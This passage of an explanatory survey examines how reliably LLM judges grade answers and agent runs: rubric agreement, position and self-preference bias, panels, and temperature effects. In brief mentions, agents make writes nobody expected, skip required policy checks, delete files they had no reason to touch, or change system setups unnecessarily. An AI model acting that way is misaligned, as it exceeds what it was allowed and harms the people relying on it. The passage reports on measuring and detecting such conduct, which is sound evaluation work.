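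Checks on writes can also fail for lack of evidence. Im had another GPT-4.1-mini approve each of the agents' writes before it happened. Without this check, 11.1% of episodes contained a write where the benchmark expected none, and adding it did not significantly lower the rate. In one shop episode, the checker rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it found no confirmation that the order was still pending. The tool's result included the status 950 characters in, but the checker received only the first 800 characters of each message. Similarly, GPT-5-mini became strict when it saw only the last screen of a phone agent's run.

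Comparing databases also misses some violations. Im cites work by Rabinovich and colleagues, which found that on the same airline tasks, 8% to 17% of calls that changed data violated the policy even though the final state was correct. An agent might skip a required check on a customer who turns out to be eligible anyway. The final database would then be correct, and the violation would appear only in the trajectory.

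### Smaller questions and better agreement

LLM judges can do much better when someone has already turned the requirements into specific questions. In *SkillForgeBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 842 tasks built around skills, which are packages of written instructions for a kind of work, such as checking a paper's citations. Each task has one rubric for the files the agent produces and another for the steps it takes. Two experts split the draft criteria into single requirements and wrote explicit pass and fail conditions for each.

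Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 as a judge by comparing its decisions with human judgments on 941 rubric decisions, which covered 50 tasks carried out by Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and inspected the trajectory and the files Claude left behind. In two runs, it agreed with the human decisions 96.4% and 96.6% of the time, with kappas of 0.90 and 0.91. The two runs disagreed with each other on 3.3% of decisions, almost as often as either disagreed with people.

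The judge's scores for whole tasks, which an agent passes only by meeting every criterion, were also close to people's. When Opus had access to the skill, people passed 54% of its output files, and the two runs of the judge passed 52% and 56%. On the steps the agent took, people passed 20%, while the judge passed 26% in one run and 20% in the other.

GPT-4.1-mini had a much harder task in the tau2-bench study than GPT-5.5, which received a list of precise requirements. GPT-4.1-mini had to work out what the company allowed and then give a single verdict on the whole conversation. GPT-5.5 is also a stronger model and could open the files. The two studies can't show how much each difference contributed, but the results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that using a strong model doesn't ensure reliable grading if it has to apply a long policy by itself.

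Agreement with human graders also depends on which model applies the rubrics. Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the same 50 tasks and passed 30% of Opus's output files under the strict rule, 24 points below the human figure. Li and colleagues stress that both judges ranked the three agents in the same order, but Sonnet gave the runner-up, GLM-5.2, 28%, only one task fewer than Opus. The 96% agreement therefore applies only to GPT-5.5's grading of one agent, and a developer who uses the rubrics with another judge would have to check the agreement again.

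### Finding the faulty step

To fix an agent, a developer has to find its first error. Suppose an agent looks up the wrong customer in its second call, reads that customer's order in its third and refunds the order in its fourth. The refund does the damage, but the error to fix is in the second call, so a judge that blames the refund has detected the failure without finding its cause.

TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark, consists of records of agents' runs in which people have marked the errors. Agent GPA, a later method, uses separate judges to examine the agent's goal, plan and actions. Its judges found 95% of the marked errors, while a baseline judge found 55%. Dividing the work probably helps, as specific rubric items do, because each judge has less to look for.

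The 95% figure measures recall, though, and several judges will also produce more false alarms than one if each is equally cautious. GPT-4o's warnings of side effects on AgentRewardBench were nearly all false alarms. Anyone using such judges to debug an agent therefore needs to know how many of the reported errors are real.

Errors are especially easy to miss when the run ends well, because a correct result gives a judge little reason to question the steps. Im cites a 2026 study by Mohammadi in which judges found only 45% of the defects in trajectories that led to a correct final answer.

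One way to reduce the problem is to have a program check for every error that can be defined exactly, and to ask a judge only about the rest. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) did this for coding agents, using about 7,400 tasks such as completing a function or moving it to another file. It covered 11 kinds of misbehaviour, seven of which programs detect by parsing the code and comparing the files with the originals. For example, they can find invalid syntax or a deleted file that the agent had no reason to touch.

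The other four need a judge that reads the agent's log. Do and colleagues had three people label 200 runs and compared the majority label with the verdicts of three models:

| Question for the judge | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read the files it needed, and no others? | 96.5% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Did it change the computer's setup unnecessarily? | 92.5% | 98.0% | 74.0% |
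| Did it waste computing resources? | 93.5% | 98.0% | 48.0% |
| Did it do what the task required? | 72.0% | 68.5% | 70.5% |

Gemini and Claude agreed with people much more often on the three narrow questions than on the broad one. According to Do and colleagues, the broad question requires the judge to follow all the actions through a long log and work out whether their combined effect meets the requirements. For the question about files, the judge has a list of the correct files and can search the log for them. High agreement on wasted resources may also be easy to reach if agents rarely waste any.

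The exact question also limits what a developer can learn from the answer. The check on files counts a run as faulty if the agent missed a necessary file or opened an unnecessary one. Agents failed this check in up to 98.5% of runs in one group of tasks, but the rate doesn't show how often they made each mistake, and the two need different fixes.

Do and colleagues chose Gemini 3 Flash as the judge for all four questions. It graded one agent, Agno running on GPT-5, as failing to do what was required in 98% of the tasks that involved executing or testing code. Since its grades matched people's on only 72% of runs for that question, someone should read a sample of those logs before concluding that the agent almost never succeeds.

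## Which model is used as the judge

Two models given the same prompt can grade the same answers quite differently, as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did on the files that one agent produced. A model that grades well on one kind of task may grade poorly on another, so no single ranking of judges applies to all tasks.

### GPT models and open models on the same tests

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models in March and April 2026, all at temperature 0. In each of the three benchmarks they used, the judge sees two answers and chooses the better one. MT-Bench is the set of chatbot questions from 2023, with people's votes as the ground truth. JudgeBench has 350 pairs labelled by which answer is correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The table gives Cohen's kappa for ten of the judges, with their ranks among the 21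 in brackets.

| Judge | Reasoning before the verdict | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Not a reasoning model | 0.45 (8) | 0.31 (18) | 0.75 (18) |
| GPT-4.1 | Not a reasoning model | 0.45 (9) | 0.49 (14) | 0.81 (14) |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 0.46 (7) | 0.61 (9) | 0.88 (5) |
| gpt-oss-120b | Apparently on | 0.44 (12) | 0.69 (6) | 0.88 (3) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 0.49 (3) | 0.55 (13) | 0.83 (12) |
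| Kimi K2.5 | Off | 0.46 (6) | 0.72 (4) | 0.87 (7) |
| GLM-5 | Off | 0.44 (11) | 0.60 (11) | 0.84 (9) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Not a reasoning model | 0.47 (5) | 0.28 (20) | 0.77 (17) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 0.49 (2) | 0.88 (1) | 0.88 (4) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Limited | 0.51 (1) | 0.84 (2) | 0.90 (1) |

Guessing on JudgeBench gives the right answer half the time, so GPT-4o's kappa of 0.31 means it chose correctly in only 67% of pairs. DeepSeek V3.2 was right in 79%, GPT-5.4 in 81% and gpt-oss-120b in 85%. GPT-5.4 and gpt-oss-120b differ by about 15 pairs, and their order could easily reverse on a different set of 350 pairs.

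The comparison between them is also uneven. Norman and colleagues switched off reasoning in GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 to make the judges comparable and to stop long reasoning from cutting off the verdict. They list no such setting for gpt-oss-120b. Its lead may therefore come from reasoning, and GPT-5.4 might do better with reasoning on. But a good score doesn't require reasoning, since Claude Opus 4.6 came first without it.

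The rankings vary widely between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, while gpt-oss-120b ranked 12th on MT-Bench, 6th on JudgeBench and 3rd on RewardBench. This is partly because all 21 kappas on MT-Bench lie between 0.38 and 0.51, so a tiny difference can move a judge several places. On JudgeBench they range from 0.27 to 0.88. The benchmarks also test different abilities, and a judge that is good at predicting which answer people like can still be bad at recognising which one is correct.

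All three tests give only indirect evidence about grading against a reference answer, because the judge compares two answers and has no reference. GPT-4o's poor result on JudgeBench is a reason not to let it grade difficult answers unaided, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o is bad at matching short answers to a reference.

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested 37 mostly older models as judges that grade one answer at a time. The models graded 534 labelled items, such as answers that might encourage illegal behaviour or contradict a reference. GPT-4o and several open models with at least 32 billion parameters, including the reasoning model QwQ, agreed closely with the labels, although only one person had labelled each item. The best prompt depended heavily on the model.

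Practical problems ruled out some models as judges. Most of the smallest models could not reliably return a verdict in the required format. Biskupski and Kleber had to exclude OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini from a test about detecting harmful text because the models' content filters blocked items that seemed harmful.

### How much of the gap comes from ties

Norman and colleagues report that every judge's raw agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points higher than its kappa. A typical judge had a raw agreement of about 85% and a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to agreement by chance, which they put at about one third because there are three possible labels: first answer better, second answer better, or tie.

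Rearranging the formula for kappa shows how much chance agreement these two figures would require:

E = (A − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.85 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) = 0.71

That is more than twice the one third they assume. The likely reason is that the two figures cover different items. The raw agreement leaves out every pair that people called a tie, but the kappa appears to include them. If chance agreement really is one third, a kappa of 0.48 implies this raw agreement with ties included:

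A = 0.48 × (1 − 1/3) + 1/3 = 0.65

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found almost the same figure for GPT-4, 66%, when they counted ties. On these assumptions, about 20 points of the gap come from leaving out ties and 17 from the correction for chance. The correction still matters, but the comparison makes its effect look about twice as large as it is.

### The order and length of the answers

A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of its position. Evaluators detect this position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4 for gpt-oss-120b, 8 for GPT-5.4, 9 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 19 for Qwen 3 8B.

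This average can hide many unstable verdicts. MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of only 2 points, but it changed its verdict on 18% of the MT-Bench pairs when the two answers were swapped. Some changes favoured the first answer and others the second, so they mostly cancelled out. Gpt-oss-120b changed its verdict on 5% of these pairs and GPT-5.4 on 11%. On the harder JudgeBench pairs, both models changed their verdicts about 11% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini did so 38% of the time.

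Older open models can be much worse. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested compressed versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Swapping the order of the answers reversed the winner in 55.4% of cases overall and in 78.8% for Gemma. Random choice can't explain these rates, because if a judge ignores the order and chooses a given answer with probability p each time, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%.

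The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the answers in swapped order, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This cancels out the bias but doubles the number of requests and discards any real preference the judge had in the tied pairs. A judge that passes or fails a single answer doesn't have position bias.

Early studies also found that judges favoured long answers, but in Norman and colleagues' tests, the correlation between a judge's verdicts and the difference in length between the answers was at most 0.01 for all 21 models. They warn that they used only one prompt and one measure of length. The correlation doesn't separate length from quality, so it can't show how a judge would treat two equally good answers of different lengths.

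### Choosing between strict and lenient models

Kappa alone is a poor basis for choosing a judge, because it doesn't show whether the judge is strict or lenient.

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 413 questions about US law, each with a rubric written by practising attorneys. An answer passes only if it meets every rubric item (nine on average) and the authorities it cites check out. Three attorneys and three candidate judge models graded 341 rubric items from 45 answers. The table compares each model's grades with the attorneys' majority grades, under which 67.7% of the items passed.

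| Judge | Items passed | False passes, share of all items | False fails, share of all items | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 66.3% | 5.6% | 7.0% | 87.4% | 0.715 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% | 87.4% | 0.726 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% | 3.2% | 10.3% | 86.5% | 0.708 |

Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 although Gemini's kappa was slightly higher, because GPT-5.4's errors were more balanced, which matters when an answer has to meet every item. GPT-5.4's verdicts on whole answers matched the attorneys' in 39 of 45 cases (86.7%), so its errors on single items led to fewer mismatches than independent errors would have.

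GPT-5.4 is the better choice for estimating a success rate, but it passed about 17% of the items that the attorneys failed (5.6 / 32.3), while Gemini passed 9%. A developer who wants to be sure that passed answers are right might therefore prefer Gemini.

All three judges scored higher than the 83.4% rate at which the attorneys agreed with one another, but the judges' scores measure agreement with the attorneys' majority verdict, which is easier to reach. With three attorneys and two possible verdicts, a pairwise agreement of 83.4% means that the attorneys were unanimous on about 75% of the items and split two to one on the rest. Each attorney therefore agreed with the majority about 92% of the time on average. That figure is somewhat inflated, because each attorney's own vote counts towards the majority, but it casts doubt on whether the judges did better.

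Strictness can also be hard to tell from a difference in standards. *ProMemAgent* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that is supposed to remind people of things at the right moment, such as buying oat milk when they pass a grocery shop. A judge decides whether a reminder matches the reference. The paper compared two judges with two people on 100 responses and found that GPT-5.6 Luna was stricter than GPT-5-mini, the judge used in the study.

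| | Agreement with person 1 | Agreement with person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 95.7% |
| The other person | 93.9% | 93.9% |

GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with person 2 more often than GPT-5-mini did. The percentages fit a total of 115 verdicts, probably because some responses concerned several reminders. If that total is right, the two people disagreed on seven verdicts, and GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with person 2 on all seven. It disagreed with both people on five others, compared with two for GPT-5-mini. Person 2 therefore agreed with GPT-5.6 Luna on seven of the 12 verdicts where it disagreed with person 1.

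A judge's strictness also depends on its prompt, as with GPT-5 on groundedness, and on the evidence it gets, as with GPT-5-mini on phone tasks. A developer can therefore compare two models' strictness only if both get the same prompt and evidence.

### When a new judge barely changes the score

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares five judges on a test of whether models make safe decisions for robots. The model being tested receives one or more images and an instruction, then chooses a response, such as refusing, asking a question or going ahead with precautions. A program compares the type of response with a reference answer. If they match, an LLM judge uses the images and the reference answer to check whether the model identified the risk and proposed a suitable action.

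Two experts agreed on labels for 300 single-image responses and passed 144. The published rates imply these counts for the judges:

| Judge | Kappa | False passes | False fails | Responses passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 7 | 12 | 139 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.83 | 9 | 17 | 136 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.81 | 12 | 17 | 139 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.75 | 15 | 23 | 136 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.71 | 19 | 25 | 138 |

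GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, and the two open models were the least accurate. Cui and colleagues chose GPT-5 as their judge, then had Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash regrade the answers of five models. No model's score changed by more than 1.5 points.

That is reassuring about the scores, but it is weak evidence that the individual verdicts were right. Qwen3.8-Flash made 44 errors and GPT-5 made 19, yet they passed almost the same number of responses because most of the errors cancelled out. Switching to a much worse judge could therefore leave an average score unchanged. The LLM judge also did not assess responses of the wrong type, which the program had already failed. These made up 27% of Claude Opus 5.5's single-image responses and more than half of those from a small Qwen model.

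### Favouring its own answers

A judge may score its own answers higher than other models' answers because its own are better. Awuni and colleagues ran a fairer test with their four model families, keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Each judge compared answers from smaller or larger models, never its own. The table shows the average share of comparisons that each family's answers won. When a judge's verdicts for the two orders of the answers conflicted, the comparison counted as half a win.

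| Family of the answers | Judge from the same family | The other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

All four judges favoured answers from their own model family. Comparing only the scores a judge gave its own family with those it gave the others would have missed this for Yi, whose judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% and the other families' answers an average of 50.1%. The two figures are close because the judge's bias offset the weakness of Yi's answers, which the other judges rated lowest. The same comparison would have doubled the Qwen judge's apparent bias to 16 points, because Qwen's answers were the strongest.

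Judges may prefer answers from their own model family because the wording is more predictable to them. On average, they assigned each word fragment in those answers about twice the probability they assigned to one in another family's answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated preference by 61%. Awuni and colleagues present this as an association and don't claim that predictability causes the preference.

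Precise criteria don't remove the problem. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used requirements that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or passing a test of some code. They looked only at requirements that an output had failed:

Self-preference ratio = false pass rate on the judge's own outputs / false pass rate on unrelated models' outputs

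| Judge | Following instructions | Code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.5 | 20.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3 | 0.8 |

The instruction-following figures are uncertain, and the ratios for GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b are statistically compatible with no bias. GPT-5's ratio of 20 on code is high, but GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, at 97%. It probably passed very little of the other models' faulty code, which would make the ratio large even if it passed only a small share of its own faulty code.

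Models may also rate their own work too highly for reasons other than favouritism. A model that misses a flaw while writing a program may miss it again while reading the program, and a strong model's mistakes are likely to be subtler than a weak one's. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias remains when they control for difficulty, but the ratios in the table don't separate these causes. The cause makes little difference to a published score. On medical conversations, GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did, which could decide which of two leading models ranks first.

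Hiding the names of the models does little to stop judges from favoring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the names removed only about 8% of this bias, and the bias persisted in seven of eight judges when the ranking criteria were removed.

Legal Research Bench reports that judges were not lenient towards models from their own provider, which seems to contradict these results. Its evidence is that each judge agreed with the attorneys least often on those models. But low agreement only shows that a judge made more errors. If most of those errors were passing answers that the attorneys had failed, they would be evidence of leniency, and the comparison doesn't show whether they were. The sample of 45 answers is also small.

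Better evidence of impartiality comes from short answers, where Gemini-2.5-Flash agreed with people about as often on its own answers as on GPT-4o's. It had a reference answer, so its judgments depended little on taste. Pombal and colleagues likewise found that the bias was much stronger when judges chose between two answers than when they checked answers against a rubric. Using a judge from a different family than the models under test is a simple precaution in either case.

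### Panels of judges

Another precaution is to let several models vote. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right more often than any of them:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

If all three always make the same errors, the majority is right only 90% of the time, and the extra judges add nothing.

Real panels are in between. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on questions about what can be inferred from a piece of text. Together they gave only as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a figure of 3.51 for ten open models that compared answers, so even a unanimous vote of all ten gave no more evidence than 3.51 independent votes.

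The standard formula for n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ shows why adding more of them soon stops helping:

Effective number of judges = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For ten judges, an effective number of 3.51 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21. At that correlation, 20 judges would be equivalent to 4.0 independent judges, and a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 1/0.21, or about 4.8.

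Using different models as judges only partly reduces the errors they share. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two Qwen judges that differed only in the random seed used for training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. The average correlation between different models was 0.24. Repeated votes by a single model probably share even more errors.

Panels reduce self-preference because each model casts only one of the votes on its own answers. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five models from different families was less biased than its members and at least as accurate, though some bias remained. The quality of the members mattered more than their variety. The choice of members also affects the results. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of results differed between other panels and one that represented all four model families equally.

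A panel also cannot correct a bias that all its members share, such as the strictness of both judges in the second version of FACTS Grounding.

### The newest models

Tests of judges lag behind the release of new models. Detailed tests of GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge of desktop tasks and customer service gave mixed results, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's grades for legal reasoning were inconsistent with those given by law students. There is much less evidence on GPT-6 models.

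Cui and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to review 1,697 draft reference annotations for their robot benchmark. A human expert reviewed each one separately, and the two gave the same verdict on 1,571, or 92.6%. But they agreed that an annotation was faulty in only 26 cases, compared with 1,545 where both considered it correct, and they disagreed on the other 126. Kappa is therefore between 0.25 and 0.27, depending on how the disagreements were divided.

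GPT-6 Astra may still be a good reviewer. Experts rechecked all 152 annotations that at least one side had rejected and revised or removed 136 of them, so most of the warnings were justified. The published counts don't show how many warnings came from the model and how many from people. Checking draft annotations is also a different task from grading another model's answers.

None of the comparisons described here measured how well any GPT-6 model, Claude Opus 5.5, or the open models GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax-M3 grade answers or agents' actions against human labels. The open models appear in these benchmarks only as the models under test. Newer models are not always better judges. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had a kappa of 0.37 on JudgeBench with its reasoning switched off, while GPT-4.1-mini, which is almost a year older, reached 0.47.

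## Temperature and repeated runs

The same model with the same prompt can return different verdicts on the same answer. Some of this variation comes from temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each next word. The rest comes from the way servers run the model.

### How temperature changes a verdict

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T:

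P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum covers all possible tokens. Suppose a judge has to write "1" for correct or "0" for incorrect, and would write "1" 70% of the time at temperature 1. With only two options, the formula raises the odds of 70 to 30 to the power 1/T:

| Temperature | Probability of "1" |
|---|---|
| 2 | 60% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.25 | 97% |
| 0 | 100% |

The formula would divide by zero at temperature 0, so the software simply picks the token with the highest score.

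At a lower temperature, the judge gives its most likely verdict more often. If the answer in this example is wrong, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises the chance of a false pass from 70% to 100%.

Many judges write an explanation before the verdict, and temperature then affects every word of the explanation. If the model happens to begin a sentence with "however", it may find a fault that it would otherwise have overlooked.

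### Why verdicts vary at temperature 0

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the result. With three significant digits, for example:

(1,230 + 4) + 4 = 1,230, because each sum rounds back down to 1,230

1,230 + (4 + 4) = 1,240, because 1,238 rounds up

A model calculates each token's score by adding many floating-point numbers, and because of rounding, adding them in a different order can change the score very slightly. That can change which token the model chooses if the top two are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists LLM judging among the uses in which people wrongly assume identical output at temperature 0.

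In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), repeating one typical calculation 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave exactly the same result every time. People often attribute differences between repeated runs to the chip's parallel processors, which may finish in an unpredictable order, but this result shows that the explanation is incomplete.

The main cause is batching. A server processes requests from several users together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. The software splits up the additions differently depending on the batch size. The same request can therefore get one verdict from a judge at a quiet hour and another at a busy one.

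The small differences carry over from one step of the calculation to the next and eventually alter the text, as *LLM-42* (2026) describes. Reasoning models are especially prone to this. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), rounding differences in their first few tokens can grow into different chains of thought. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the random seed doesn't help, because it makes the random draws repeatable but not the arithmetic.

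Developers who run an open model on their own servers can remove this variation with software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a mode for SGLang, a program for running language models. The mode slowed SGLang by 34% on average, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version. It also accepts a seed for each request, so runs are repeatable even above temperature 0. People who use a hosted model depend on the provider to make runs repeatable.

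In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had eleven hosted and open models choose the safer answer in each pair twice at temperature 0. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its votes, Llama 3 70B 4.2% and GPT-4o 3.1%, while one Mistral model changed none. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant attribute the changes to batching combined with near-ties, so a changed vote may just mean that the judge considered the two answers about equally safe.

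### Temperature and reasoning effort in GPT models

OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't let users set the temperature, according to a table that users compiled in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. GPT-5.2 is an exception and accepts a temperature at its default reasoning effort, "none". According to a later thread, GPT-5.4 also accepts one if the request doesn't specify an effort, while GPT-5 rejects it.

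According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models as of November 2026, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not accept the reasoning effort setting "none", which turns reasoning off. If developers can still set the temperature only when reasoning is off, they can't lower it for a judge built on any of these models.

Reasoning effort controls how much a model thinks before it answers, with levels that run from "none" to "max" depending on the model. It does not control how randomly the model chooses words, so two runs at the same effort can still end in different verdicts. More reasoning may make verdicts somewhat more consistent. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how often judges contradict themselves when the order of two answers is swapped. Gpt-oss-120b became slightly more consistent as its effort rose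 from low to high.

Reasoning also counts toward the limit on output length. If a developer allows a judge only 300 tokens because the verdict is a single digit, the model can run out while it is still reasoning and return no verdict, and the developer still pays for the request. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first.

### The Coin Flip Judge

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested how temperature affects single verdicts. The 29 tasks covered ten categories, including writing, coding and mathematics, and each had one answer by GPT-4o-mini and one by GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judged which answer was better, or called a tie, 50 times per task at temperature 1 and 10 times at temperature 0. The flip rate is the share of runs whose verdict differs from the judge's most common verdict on that task.

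| Judge | Flip rate at temperature 1 | Flip rate at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

Flip rates varied widely between tasks. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 8 of the 29 tasks, and GPT-4.1-mini never changed its verdict on 10. Each model had a flip rate above 20% on 8 other tasks.

Yagubyan writes that about one in seven verdicts would change on a rerun, but that figure is the chance that a single run differs from the usual verdict. The chance that two runs differ from each other is higher, because either one can differ from the usual verdict. It is roughly one in five, based on the published figures for stable and unstable tasks.

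The test was deliberately hard. When the judges scored the answers separately, they gave both sets more than 9 out of 10 on average, so there was often little difference between them. A judge that compares a short answer with a reference will rarely face such close decisions.

Yagubyan suspects that variation in OpenAI's servers explains the flips that remained at temperature 0, but position bias may account for many of them. The order of the two answers was random in each run, apparently even at temperature 0, so the judge did not always receive the same prompt. A judge that always chose the first answer would have a flip rate near 50% even if the servers added no variation, and GPT-4.1-mini reached 50% on one task. Repeating the test with a fixed order would show how many of the flips come from position bias.

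### Two tests in which temperature hardly mattered

Verma and colleagues varied the temperature in their test of tool-call judges. When Qwen3-32B scored Llama 3.3 70B's calls at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, its average alignment with the rule-based program changed by at most 0.6 points. When gpt-oss-120b scored Llama 3.1 8B's calls, the largest difference was 0.25 points.

Feng, Wang and colleagues also found that temperature barely changed how often a judge contradicted itself. Their test suite, Sage, has six answers to each of 650 questions, and the judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. They ran two Qwen3 models as judges at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9 and counted the pairs on which the two verdicts conflicted. On the harder set, where one model had written all six answers, the 4-billion-parameter judge contradicted itself on about 38% of pairs at every temperature,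 and the 30-billion-parameter judge on 40.5% to 41.5%.

Verma and colleagues reported only averages, which can stay the same while many individual verdicts change. The Sage results are better evidence that individual verdicts were steady, because random changes would have produced more contradictions. On the easier set, the smaller judge gave contradictory verdicts on 12.3% of pairs at temperature 0.1 and 12.7% at temperature 0.9. If the higher temperature had reversed 5% of its verdicts at random, the second figure would have been about 19%.

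In another experiment for Sage, a judge compared 800 pairs of answers 20 times each. Feng, Wang and colleagues estimate that a single verdict matches the judge's usual one at least 97% of the time. So the flip rates of 13% to 14% in Yagubyan's study don't apply to every judge and task. Flip rates depend on how close the answers are and how strongly the model favours one verdict.

### Changed verdicts and unchanged averages

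Suppose a judge grades the same 100 answers twice:

| | Second run: pass | Second run: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run: pass | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| First run: fail | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The judge changed 12 verdicts, but the pass rate was 60% both times because six changes went each way.

Changes rarely cancel out so exactly. If c verdicts change and each change is equally likely to go either way, the number of passes typically moves by about √c. The pass rate would then move by about 3.5 percentage points with 12 changes among 100 answers, but by about 0.35 points with 1,200 changes among 10,000. Verma and colleagues averaged over thousands of workflows, so random changes would barely have moved their results even if they had been common.

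Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's figures fit this pattern. If the rerun covered all 2,303 pairs, GPT-4 Turbo changed about 131 votes. The square root of 131 is about 11, or 0.5% of the pairs, which matches the 0.5-point change in win rates. The share of votes that changed, 5.7%, is larger than the gap between many models on leaderboards, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant warn, but leaderboards compare averages, so the relevant figure is the 0.5-point change in win rates.

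Yagubyan estimates that one run of a 100-question benchmark would contain about 14 incorrect outcomes. The study has no human labels, so "incorrect" means only that a verdict differs from the judge's usual one. Many of these differences would cancel out in the score, leaving a typical random error of about 3 points, based on the published flip rates. That could still reverse the order of two closely matched models.

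A judge's ranking of responses can stay steady even when its scores vary between runs. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a judge scored how flattering 30 responses were on a scale from −10 to +10, five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the correlation between the average scores and the intended level of flattery stayed at about 0.88. The three intended levels were mostly far apart on the scale, so an error of a point could seldom change the order of the responses. The same error would matter more for responses of similar quality.

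### What voting does

A common remedy for random variation is to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. If each run is right with probability p, independently of the others, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), because either run can be the wrong one.

A majority of three is right if all three runs are right or if exactly two are:

Chance that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

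| Chance that one run is right | Chance that two runs disagree | Chance that a majority of three is right | Chance that a majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.972 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.648 | 0.683 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.352 | 0.317 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.028 | 0.009 |

Voting helps when the judge is right more than half the time on an item and hurts when it is wrong more than half the time. It removes random variation but strengthens a consistent error. The rate of disagreement between runs doesn't distinguish the two cases, because a judge that is right 90% of the time disagrees with itself as often as one that is right 10% of the time.

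Since p varies from item to item, voting can make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate. Suppose a judge is always right on 80 of 100 answers, right 60% of the time on ten, and right 10% of the time on the other ten. The expected number of correct verdicts is:

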